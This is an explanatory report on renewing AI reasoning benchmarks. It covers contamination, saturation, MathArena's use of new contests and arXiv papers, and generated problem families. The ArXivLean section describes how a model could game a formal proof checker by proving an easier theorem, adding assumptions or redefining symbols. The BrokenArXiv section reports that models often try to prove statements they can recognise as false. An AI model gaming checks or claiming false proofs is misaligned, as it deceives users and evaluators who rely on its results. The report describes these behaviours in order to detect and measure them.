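# How often to renew reasoning benchmarks, with new competition problems or generated ones

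## Why reasoning benchmarks wear out and where new problems come from

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems and a rule for marking the answers, used to measure how well an AI model works through questions in mathematics, science or programming. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and write text in reply to a prompt. An evaluator gives every model the same problems and reports the share each one got right. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers use them to compare models.

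Some benchmarks keep the same name when their problems change. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for US school students, has new questions every year, so an AIME score means little without the year. Each fixed set of problems, such as AIME 2025 or AIME 2026, is an edition of the benchmark.

A benchmark is informative if its scores both reflect ability and separate the models that take it. Scores stop reflecting ability when a model gets answers right for reasons other than an ability to solve such problems. They stop separating models when all the models of interest score about the same. Either can happen quickly. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, began in 2025 by testing models on that year's mathematics competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the project, reports that models had exhausted those tests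 within a year.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination happens when a model is exposed to the test problems, or close variants of them, during training or when developers choose between versions of it. Developers collect training text in bulk from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test item appears word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears after a superficial change such as a synonym, a paraphrase or an added opening sentence. Chen and colleagues count reworded copies as contamination, but researchers disagree about this because it is hard to tell whether a model that solves a reworded problem is remembering or reasoning.

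A test can also lose its value without any of its problems entering the training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also count using benchmark scores to tune a training run or select a model as contamination. Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that did best on AIME 2024. Some of that version's lead was luck, so its AIME 2024 score will overstate its ability, even if none of the ten versions was trained on any of the questions.

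In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically similar and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models tie at a low score, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a better model may still score higher. By their measure, nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. Contest mathematics has also reached this point. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026 about three months after students sat the papers. The test has 30 problems, so a better model could solve only about one more.

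A benchmark can saturate without anything having gone wrong. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the benchmark was a valid measure, saturation means that models can now do the task. Contamination, however, always damages the measurement. An invented example shows that the two problems are separate. Two models take tests of 30 problems each, and Model B is better at mathematics than Model A.

| Invented test | Model A's score | Model B's score |
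|---|---|---|
| Hard problems that leaked into A's training data | 25 | 18 |
| Fresh problems, equally hard | 9 | 18 |
| Easy problems, kept secret | 30 | 30 |
| Fresh problems, equally easy | 30 | 30 |

The leaked test is far from saturated, but it ranks the models in the wrong order. New problems of the same difficulty would fix this. The secret test has no contamination, but it is too easy to show that B is better. It needs harder problems; tighter secrecy or new problems that are just as easy wouldn't help. Hard problems from an old textbook would do little to fix the leaked test's contamination.

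Contamination and saturation often occur together, because leaked problems push scores towards the ceiling. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024 when the best models were also solving around 90% of the problems in newer short-answer contests. A near-perfect score on AIME 2024 could therefore have come from memory, skill or both, and an evaluator could not tell which from the score alone.

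### Two supplies of new problems

Evaluators first tried to protect the problems they already had. Chen and colleagues review the main defences and find a weakness in each. A canary string, a unique marker inside a dataset, lets developers find the dataset and filter it out, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants a higher score from training on the data. Encryption fails if the key leaks. Withholding the answers prevents outsiders from checking results or studying errors. Chen and colleagues also describe two ways to change the problems instead: collecting material that postdates the models' training, or regenerating the material in an existing benchmark.

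One way to get new problems is to harvest them, which means reusing problems that outsiders wrote for another purpose. Suppose the first AIME paper of 2025, which students sat on February 6, had included this made-up question: how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 2? There are 142 multiples of 7 in that range, and 71 of them are even, so the answer is 71. An evaluator who copied the question into a test for AI models would be harvesting it.

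A harvested problem is valuable because of its date. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which no new data entered its training, and a model with a cutoff in December 2024 cannot have learned from a paper that appeared the following February. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this date check to a test made of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of October 29, 2026, the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, earlier than any solution to those problems. The check covers only the question itself, and a similar older question may have been online for years.

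Problems can also be generated from a pattern rather than selected by date. Replacing the numbers in the question with slots gives "How many positive integers below N are divisible by p but not by q?" A small program, the generator, fills the slots, for instance with a random N and two different prime numbers for p and q. An answer program computes the solution by counting the multiples of p below N and subtracting the multiples of p × q. With N = 1,000, p = 7 and q = 2, it returns 71, as before, and with N = 5,000, p = 11 and q = 3, it returns 454 − 151 = 303.

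A problem family is the set of questions that one template, generator and answer program can produce, and each question is an instance of the family. The contest question that suggested the template is the family's source problem. The literature has no settled name for a maintained collection of problem families, so this report calls it a "problem registry". A registry can supply a thousand new questions this afternoon, whereas the next AIME is in February. But if they all require counting multiples and subtracting, a model that has learned to do that will solve all of them. Balunovic and colleagues object to altered problems because they use new numbers but require the same line of reasoning.

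### The main contests

Most harvested mathematics problems come from a few competitions, which differ in the kind of answer they require. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the Mathematical Association of America's AIME as two exams of 15 problems each, with every answer a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark these answers by simple comparison, and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), also for high-school students, supplies short-answer problems too. MathArena took 33 problems from the February 2026 tournament, leaving out those that required a proof or a construction.

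Other contests ask for full proofs. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which the AIME is a qualifier, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each have six problems, and the Putnam competition for US undergraduates has twelve. Someone has to read each proof to mark it, so a new edition takes much more work to grade. With so few problems, it also gives only a rough comparison between models. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends these contests for following the progress of the field as a whole and advises against using them to rank models. Proof contests are now within reach of models too, as GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO.

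### Origin, access and renewal

"Generated", "private" and "renewed" describe separate properties of a benchmark, though discussions of renewal often treat them as inseparable. "Generated" refers to where the problems come from, "private" to who can read them, and "renewed" to whether the problems in use ever change. An evaluator could run a generator once, publish the resulting file and use it for five years. The file would then leak like any other published file, even though a program wrote it.

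Besides harvesting or generating problems, an evaluator can commission experts to write them. The best-known examples are FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from dozens of subjects.

| Benchmark | Origin | Can outsiders read the problems? | Do the problems change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Harvested | Yes | No; next year's contest makes a new edition |
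| ArXivMath (MathArena) | Harvested from new research papers | Yes | Monthly versions |
| Project Euler (MathArena) | Harvested from a website of programming puzzles | Yes, but MathArena withholds the answers | Weekly updates |
| FrontierMath | Written for the test | Only 12 of 338 | Rarely; a corrected version came out in June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Written for the test | Yes, 2,500 of them; a further set is private | The 2,500 are a fixed set |
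| A file of instances, generated once | Generated | Yes | No |
| A secret registry with monthly draws | Generated | No | Monthly |

The last two rows are hypothetical. They have the same origin and would age very differently.

### The case for and against private, hand-written sets

Commissioning problems gives evaluators more control over difficulty than any contest does. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions submitted questions. The organisers tested each question on leading models before any person reviewed it, and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and the public set holds 2,500. FrontierMath's problems are also difficult, and they are kept secret. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes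 a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify results on such sets without seeing the problems, that the owners may give only some companies access, and that most groups cannot afford to make them. They also note that extremely hard problems make it difficult to track the progress of weaker and cheaper models. However, they are wrong to describe Humanity's Last Exam as private. Phan and colleagues released its 2,500 questions and hold back only a separate set, to detect models that have overfitted to the public one. The objection about secrecy applies instead to FrontierMath, though Humanity's Last Exam is the best example of the high cost.

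Some evidence supports the critics of secrecy. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Any benchmark can contain mistakes, but few people can report them when almost nobody is allowed to read the problems. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, went through a public review after its release.

AI developers have also had unequal access to benchmark problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. In the forum discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed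 not to train on the material, and one reader replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing.

The holdout problems allow a rough test of whether the access has inflated OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on those Epoch had held out. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what training on the answers would be expected to produce. But the held-out groups contain only about 53 and 20 problems, so the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

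The $500,000 that Balunovic and colleagues cite is the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, which offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That comes to $200 for each question in the public set, not counting the reviewers' time. *EternalMath* (2026), which presents a benchmark generated by a program from theorem templates, compares this cost with that of its own method, where the main expense is a limited number of language model calls per template and people only audit the results. The comparison favours the paper's own approach and considers the price of questions, not their quality. Still, a group that wants to replace its problems several times a year could hardly pay for a new prize pool each time.

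Keeping problems secret does not ensure that a benchmark lasts, either. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets had little effect on saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence on its own. FrontierMath, whose problems are secret, is a more direct example. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4. By then AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once and Epoch had declared it saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Humanity's Last Exam still had plenty of room for improvement, even though anyone can download its questions. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, both with tools.

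Some evaluators doubt that more problems of the familiar kind will help for long, whoever writes them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that easily graded, text-only questions that an expert can finish in several hours no longer challenge the best models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this is slightly overstated for specialised knowledge, but it looks right for mathematics. As one replacement, Epoch proposes a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, with a program to check any solution a model submits.

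## How MathArena turns new competitions into tests

In 2025 MathArena ran models on new competition problems within days of their release, before developers had time to train on them. Balunovic and colleagues collected 162 problems from seven sources and tested more than 50 models. The problems were free, and the queries cost about $2,000.

| Source | Time of year | Problems in 2025 | Required answer |
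|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | February | 30 | Whole number |
| HMMT | February | 30 | Short answer |
| USAMO | March | 6 | Proof |
| BRUMO (Brown University) | April | 30 | Short answer |
| CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon University) | Spring | 40 | Short answer |
| IMO | July | 6 | Proof |
| Project Euler | All year | 20 | Number, usually found by writing code |

The team also planned to add three university tournaments in November and the Putnam in December. Even then, there would have been no contest from August to October.

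### One contest, from release to leaderboard

The MathArena team looks for contests with a good reputation and difficult problems, such as HMMT's February tournament. Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for younger pupils, did not qualify in 2025 because models could already solve it.

Next, the team turns the organisers' documents into clean text. For HMMT 2026, a text-recognition model converted the PDF files, and people then checked and corrected every problem. Checking matters because a small error, such as a lost exponent, can make a problem unsolvable. Every model would then fail it, and the problem would look very hard.

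MathArena runs models on the problems a few hours to a few days after the contest ends. It tests only models that compete for the highest score overall, the highest score among open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), or the best score at a given price. Each model runs with the settings its developer recommends. The team doesn't look for higher-scoring settings, because that would fit the model to the test.

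A model may answer the same question differently each time, so MathArena runs each model four times on every problem and averages the scores. The 30 problems of HMMT 2025 produced 120 answers per model. xAI's Grok 4 got 111 right, a score of 92.5%.

MathArena prompts the model to put its final answer in a box, using a standard formatting command. A parser program extracts the answer and converts it into an expression in SymPy, a free software library for algebra. If the official answer is √2/2 and a model writes 1/√2, comparing them as text would mark the model wrong, but SymPy can determine that they are equal.

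Parsers make mistakes, and in a contest of 30 problems each problem is worth more than three percentage points. MathArena therefore also uses a language model to compare each answer with the official one. When its verdict differs from the parser's, a person checks the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that this happens for fewer than 1% of answers. The team's review software also flags very short answers, which the company hosting the model may have cut off, and cases where the right answer appears in the model's working but not in the box.

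The scores then go on a public leaderboard, where anyone can read the individual answers. A warning sign marks each model released after the contest. It means only that the developer could have trained on the problems. Grok 4's 92.5% on HMMT is marked because the model came out in July 2025, five months after the contest. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, the other two leaders in the 2025 paper, came out even later. Only models that are already out on the day of a contest can get unmarked scores, and in 2025 newer models overtook them within months.

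Balunovic and colleagues also acknowledge a smaller gap. A company could in theory update a model that runs on its own servers after the problems are released but before MathArena tests it. They consider this unlikely because developers need much longer than a few days to work new data into a model.

MathArena stops testing a model once its developer releases a strictly better one, as it did with OpenAI's o3-mini when o4-mini came out. It also drops contests whose results are no longer informative. By May 2026 the team was actively maintaining only Project Euler from the original set. The team had added the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT, but mainly to test smaller models and new training methods, since the best models now solve nearly every problem in these contests.

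### Proofs need human graders

Contest organisers don't usually publish their marking schemes for proofs, so experts on the MathArena team wrote their own for the 2025 IMO, with points for partial progress. Two judges then graded each solution independently, without knowing which model had produced it, and gave reasons for their scores. Six models each attempted six problems four times, which produced 144 proofs and required 288 gradings.

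The proofs also cost more to produce. For each proof, the model wrote 32 candidates and compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. GPT-5's 24 final proofs cost about $200, while running the same model once through a short-answer contest cost less than $5 on average.

The team has since tried two ways of reducing this work. One, in late 2025, was to ask the contests' organisers to have the AI solutions graded. The Putnam organisers accepted six sets, and the official graders marked them knowing that AI had written them. The organisers of Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian contest for undergraduates, accepted one set and did not tell the graders that it came from AI. This approach gives the most faithful comparison with human contestants, but it depends on the organisers' goodwill and shifts the work to them.

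The other was to have models do a first round of grading. For the 2026 USAMO, one model rewrote all the proofs in a standard format, so that style would affect the grade less. A jury of three models then scored each proof out of seven. If their scores were close, the proof received the lowest of the three, because model judges tend to score too high. If the scores were further apart, each judge saw the other evaluations and scored the proof again.

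People then reviewed every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* breaks down the results by judge for three models, and for those the human totals were within one percentage point of the jury's. GPT-5.4 came just as close to the human totals when it judged alone, but the other two judges were sometimes far too generous. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while people gave them 47%. The close agreement between people and the full jury is weaker evidence of the jury's accuracy because the reviewers could read its explanations, and on the two geometry problems they mostly checked the errors it had already found. People also had to rewrite most of the marking schemes that a model had drafted.

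Grading research-level proofs takes even more work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October to grade five systems on ten problems. That is 60 days of expert time for at most 50 solutions. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36.

### From contests to research papers

Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that few annual contests were hard enough to challenge the best models, and that short-answer contests might saturate as early as 2026. MathArena has since started using sources that supply new mathematics all year.

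The team also reused Math Kangaroo as a vision test, with each question's text, diagram and answer options in a single image. It made another small set, called Apex, from 2025 contest problems that leading models had failed. But most of its regular supply of problems now comes from Project Euler and arXiv, a website where mathematicians post thousands of papers a month.

| Benchmark | New problems | Monthly candidates | Kept | Marking |
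|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler | Weekly | – | The latest puzzle | The website accepts or rejects the answer |
| ArXivMath | Monthly | About 200 | About 30 | Parser and model judge |
| BrokenArXiv | Monthly | About 300 | About 50 | Model judge |
| ArXivLean | Every three months | Not reported | 41 in spring 2026 | Proof-checking software |

The answer to each ArXivMath question is a result from a paper that appeared in the previous month. Suppose an abstract states that the largest "balanced" set of points in the plane has 12 points (an invented theorem). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads the abstract and writes the question "How many points does the largest balanced set in the plane have?" It uses only abstracts at this stage so that the questions concern the papers' main results. If an abstract contains no result with a single checkable answer, the model skips it. The same model then runs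 five checks on each candidate question.

1. It asks whether someone could answer the question without seeing the paper. The invented question fails as it stands, because it does not define "balanced".
2. It compares the question with the full paper and adds any condition that the abstract left out. The theorem might hold only when no three of the points lie on a line, for example. This check repairs questions, while the other four reject them.
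3. It looks for earlier work that gives the answer away. If a paper from 2015 had conjectured that the answer was 12, a model could get the question right by recalling the conjecture.
4. It rejects papers that mention the use of AI, whether for calculations, for code or only for writing the text.
5. It searches the web for the authors' other publications in the same area. Papers by people new to a subject are more likely to contain errors or badly specified problems.

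A member of the team reviews the surviving questions and removes any that seem doubtful, trivial or uninteresting. Another review follows after models have answered, because their answers sometimes expose an ambiguity nobody had noticed. About one in seven candidate questions makes it into the test.

MathArena's rule excluding papers that disclose AI use may become a problem, because more mathematicians now use AI. The rule applies even if AI only helped with the English, but it doesn't catch undisclosed use. If disclosure becomes normal, MathArena will have to relax the rule or accept a shrinking and less typical selection of papers.

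Another possible weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is ranked on questions it chose and worded itself, which could give it an advantage. Even so, it scored 66% on ArXivMath, behind GPT-5.5 at 74%.

Models answer ArXivMath questions without web search, since a search could lead them to the source paper. They also cannot run code, because in early trials it improved scores by less than five percentage points, which the team did not think worth the extra cost. Mathematicians who use AI in their research would normally allow both, so these restrictions make the test less realistic.

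The monthly editions vary in size. MathArena's dataset listings show 17 problems for December 2025, 23 for January 2026 and 32 for February. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 49 for June, so the editions continued after the May paper. One problem was worth about six percentage points in December and two in June.

Since the paper came out, MathArena has also used its question-writing system to produce training data for models. Its *Training Datasets* offers about 2,600 ArXivMath-style questions and 3,200 BrokenArXiv-style ones. Developers can use them to give a model practice in the format of the test, though not in theorems that nobody has yet published.

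### False theorems and formal proofs

BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove something false. Gemini takes a true statement from a paper's abstract and changes it into a plausible statement that directly contradicts the original. From the invented theorem, it might produce "There is a balanced set of 13 points in the plane." The benchmark then prompts the tested model to try to prove the false statement.

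This makes marking much easier than for ordinary proofs, because any proof of the statement must be wrong and nobody has to check the mathematics. A judge model only decides what the answer attempts to do. A model gets no points for claiming to prove the statement and two for pointing out that it is false or admitting that it can't prove it. It gets one point if it changes the statement without saying so and proves the new version, or none if the new version still contradicts the paper.

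The wording of the prompt strongly affects BrokenArXiv scores. On the March 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 14% with the usual prompt, which asks for a proof. When the team instead asked whether each statement was true or false and allowed a disproof, Gemini correctly rejected 61% of the false ones. The scoring differs slightly between the two versions, but the gap suggests that Gemini often tried to prove statements it could recognise as false. The team keeps the simpler prompt because it wants to measure that behaviour, so a model's BrokenArXiv score is a poor guide to its mathematical ability.

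The figure of about 50 new problems a month also looks optimistic. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists 87 BrokenArXiv problems for February to April 2026, 56 of them in the March edition.

In ArXivLean, models must write proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. To make a problem, one model extracts a theorem from an abstract and another translates it into Lean. Two models must then agree that the translation means the same as the original, and a person reviews the result. The team first used Gemini for the translations but switched to GPT-5.4 because Gemini's were not good enough.

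A model could cheat an automatic proof checker by proving an easier theorem than the one in the question, adding a convenient assumption, or redefining a familiar symbol so that the theorem becomes trivial. MathArena's system therefore restores the original theorem before it checks the proof, rejects additional assumptions, and uses a separate tool to detect changed definitions.

MathArena updates ArXivLean only every three months because formal proofs are expensive, as models need many attempts at writing and testing code. On the first release, GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer, or about $400 for one pass through 41 problems. MathArena can wait that long between updates because the best model in the spring solved just 17% of the problems.

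### What limits the supply

Taking problems from research papers avoids the wait for new competitions, but people who collect problems still depend on other people's rules for reuse. Balunovic and colleagues wrote to every contest organiser in 2025, and all of them agreed to a licence that allows non-commercial reuse with credit. Terms differ among the newer releases. AIMS's *MathArena Platform*, a page in a Stanford archive of test results, lists one licence that forbids commercial use and another that allows it, so a company that wants to build on the data has to check the licence for each release.

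Project Euler imposes stricter conditions. The website does not publish its answers, so MathArena team members check the models' answers by submitting them by hand. Its terms also prevent MathArena from releasing the correct answers. The leaderboard is otherwise almost completely open, but outsiders can't repeat the marking for Project Euler without submitting answers themselves.

Adding new problems can also introduce mistakes in how models are run. When MathArena added Project Euler in September 2025, it let models run code up to 20 times per problem, which was more than enough for the models of the time. A few months later, a user reported that some open models seemed to be scoring too low. The team found that these models often came close to the limit, and raised it to 200. DeepSeek-v3.2's score then rose from 25% to 50%. The old limit had become outdated even though the puzzles changed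 every week.

Other errors affected only particular models:

- The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early.
- The company that runs the GLM models cut off requests after several minutes of silence, so they failed on problems that needed longer.
- Services that hosted OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models ignored the setting for how much reasoning to do and always used the medium level.

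Mistakes like these lower the scores of some models and not others, so they can change the ranking even though every model gets the same problems. Some of these mistakes were on the leaderboard for a time before the team fixed them.

MathArena's main safeguard is to reproduce developers' published scores before it releases its own. This works less well for new tests, which may have no published scores, so an evaluator that frequently renews its problems will often face this difficulty. For example, MathArena matched Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect published result on AIME 2026, but the model then did badly on a harder set of contest problems because it kept running out of space to reason. The team learned from people who run other benchmarks that the solution was a setting the developer's own software warned users not to use.

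Finally, MathArena has to run each new model on all the current tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* estimates that this costs an average of $1.26 per problem for GPT-5.5, $3.16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 cents for Step 3.5 Flash, an open model. MathArena can't afford to run every model on every test, so it drops older models and estimates some of the missing results.

### How other benchmarks harvest

Programming contests take place much more often than mathematics olympiads. LiveCodeBench collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. Evaluators can then score a model on only the problems newer than its training cutoff. As long as the developer gives an accurate cutoff date, they don't have to rush to test models in the days after a contest. Marking is also easy, since a computer can run the submitted program on test cases.

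LiveBench covers more subjects than MathArena, including coding, data analysis and mathematics. Its mathematics section includes proofs with blanks to fill in, which a program can mark. According to Balunovic and colleagues, this makes it easier than MathArena, and it does not test whether a model can write a rigorous proof of its own.

LiveAoPSBench lets evaluators retrospectively imitate a live test by choosing olympiad problems from a particular period. Despite its name, it was no longer being updated when Balunovic and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. It had no problems from that year, so it could not provide an uncontaminated test of the latest models.

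Like ArXivMath, LiveMathematicianBench draws on recent research papers. It describes itself as a monthly benchmark, and in early April 2026 its site gave March 23 as the date of the last update. Its questions are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark, but a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, without being able to derive the result.

EternalMath also starts from research papers, but each of its theorem templates can yield many questions, whereas ArXivMath gets at most a few questions from a paper and needs new papers each month.

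## How a problem registry generates new tests

A problem registry supplies new questions and answers with little effort. The programs that produce them have to be correct, because nobody reads most of the problems before models take the test.

### The three parts of a family

VeRA, a system from ByteDance, Princeton University and the University of Hong Kong, turns existing problems into families. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, use the letters T, G and V for a family's template, generator and answer program. Drawing an instance starts from a random seed r and takes three steps:

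1. θ = G(r). The generator picks the values for the slots, written together as θ (theta).
2. x = T(θ). The template turns the values into a question, x.
3. (b, y) = V(θ). The answer program checks whether the values are allowed, which makes b true or false, and computes the answer, y.

The evaluator keeps the instance only if b is true. VeRA derives r from the source problem's identifier, the generator's identifier and the draw number, so anyone with the registry can recreate any instance.

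The answer program computes the answer from θ without using the question text. It therefore can't make errors in parsing the wording, but nothing in the definition guarantees that the wording and the answer match. Most of the errors described below come from mismatches between the two.

The simplest example in the VeRA paper starts from the source problem "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" The template has slots for the two names and the two numbers. The generator picks two different names and whole numbers n and k, with 0 < k < n < 100. The answer program checks the same conditions and returns n − k. Two draws might look like this:

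| Step | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Maya, Omar, n = 61, k = 17 | Lena, Tom, n = 8, k = 3 |
| x | Maya has 61 apples and gives 17 to Omar. How many remain? | Lena has 8 apples and gives 3 to Tom. How many remain? |
| (b, y) | (true, 44) | (true, 5) |

A worse generator might pick n and k independently and draw n = 8 and k = 12. Lena cannot give away more apples than she has, so the answer program would return b = false and the evaluator would discard the draw.

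### How careless inputs spoil a family

Subtraction has one obvious condition. Harder problems often have conditions that are easy to miss. Take this invented source problem: in triangle ABC, angle A is 60°, AB = 5 and BC = 7. How long is AC? The law of cosines gives

AC = (AB + √(4 × BC² − 3 × AB²)) / 2,

which is (5 + 11) / 2 = 8. An answer program with this formula gets the source problem right. Now suppose the generator picks AB and BC independently from the whole numbers 1 to 20, which allows 400 pairs.

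| Inputs | Example | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC longer than AB | AB = 5, BC = 7 | One triangle, AC = 8 | 190 |
| BC equal to AB | AB = 6, BC = 6 | An equilateral triangle, AC = 6 | 20 |
| BC slightly shorter | AB = 8, BC = 7 | Two triangles, AC = 3 or AC = 5 | 19 |
| BC much shorter | AB = 10, BC = 8 | No triangle | 171 |

The pairs without a triangle do little harm, because the program fails on the square root of a negative number and the evaluator notices. The equilateral triangles are too easy, because the answer is already in the question. The 19 ambiguous pairs are the most dangerous. For AB = 8 and BC = 7, the program returns 5 without an error, and the evaluator would mark a model wrong for answering 3, which is also correct.

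Requiring BC to be longer than AB solves all of this. But if the evaluator also wants whole-number answers, only eight pairs are left, and a developer could cover all of them with a short practice sheet. Accepting answers that contain square roots keeps all 190 pairs.

Real problem families have the same weakness. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem where the solver must find the smallest possible sum of two numbers from their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. If the divisor is 6 and the multiple is 126, the numbers are 18 and 42, which add up to 60. If the divisor is 1 and the multiple is prime, the problem is trivial, since the numbers can only be 1 and that prime. If the divisor is larger than the multiple, no such numbers exist.

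### From hand-written templates to automatic ones

People wrote the first such families by hand. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote as code 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other after the letters are shuffled. The code version generates a string of 6 to 16 letters with exactly two E's. The answer for a string of L letters is (L − 2)/L, which gives 5/7 for SIXTEEN and 4/5 for a string of ten letters.

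The team kept the code private and planned to publish three sets of instances every quarter. Rewriting the problems also exposed mistakes in MATH. For the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2, the official answer was 1, but −2 is also a solution.

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and drew 50 instances from each. The templates include conditions such as divisibility, so that quantities like the number of people stay whole. The team checked that no original number remained in a template by mistake and that the original numbers still gave the original answer. They also read ten instances per template. After testing the models, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had solved, since a question that nearly every model fails may be wrong.

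In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 problems from MATH and LeetCode to build RV-Bench and ended up with 230 families. One began as a question about the chance that two dice add up to 4. The new version has two, three or four dice, and the range of the target sum depends on the number of dice, because three dice cannot add up to 2. Six graduate students wrote the families and checked each other's work. Language models drafted some of the code, which saved about 15 minutes per problem, but the team did not trust them to do the whole job.

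Other researchers write generators for standard tasks and puzzles instead of starting from particular problems. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for algebra, graphs, logic, games and other subjects. The library is intended mainly for training models, but it can also produce tests. It has separate settings for difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph, and style, such as the names of variables.

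*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has 44 tasks, some with many variations, and it allows for problems with more than one correct answer. One task is to place queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, which usually has several solutions. Solver software lists all the solutions in advance, and the benchmark accepts any of them. It skips instances that have no solution. The same approach would fix the ambiguous triangles above if the program returned both 3 and 5.

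More recently, language models have taken over the writing. The system that Khan and colleagues built asks a model for many versions of a family, for example 50, and keeps those that pass five automatic tests:

- The code has all the required parts.
- It runs without errors.
- Different draws give different inputs.
- The same inputs always give the same answer.
- The original inputs give the original problem and answer.

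After several rounds of training on its own successful attempts, the model passed all five tests about 79% of the time on the hardest level of MATH.

VeRA (Cheng and colleagues, revised November 2026) does the same for AIME problems. Khan and colleagues' system had already handled most of MATH and some olympiad problems, which Cheng and colleagues overlook when they write that no earlier automatic method had converted a competition-level benchmark. VeRA's advances are that it covers every problem in two years of AIME and that experts checked the results. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) also has the model invent the task. The model got about 100 keywords and eight attempts at each, and 418 tasks, roughly half, passed the filters.

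### How VeRA builds and checks a family

In VeRA, GPT-5 writes the template, the generator and the answer program from the source problem. The system runs the code on five sets of inputs, with limits on time and memory, and checks that the generator produces valid values. It then puts the source problem's values into the answer program, which must return the known answer. In the apples example, entering 5 and 2 must return 3. Finally, a language model checks each finished question for errors, contradictions and ambiguity. If a check fails, GPT-5 gets a description of what went wrong and tries again, up to 20 times per problem.

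| Source | Problems | Converted on the first attempt | Converted within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 63 | 89 |

Beyond-AIME is a set of problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. GPT-5 could not convert 11 of them, so VeRA repeats those source problems and labels them as repeats.

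Converting all of GSM8K into problem families cost about $100, or less than 8 cents per problem, while AIME problems cost about $11 each. These figures exclude the experts who later checked samples from the families. Once a family is built, generating a new instance takes only the time needed to run a small program.

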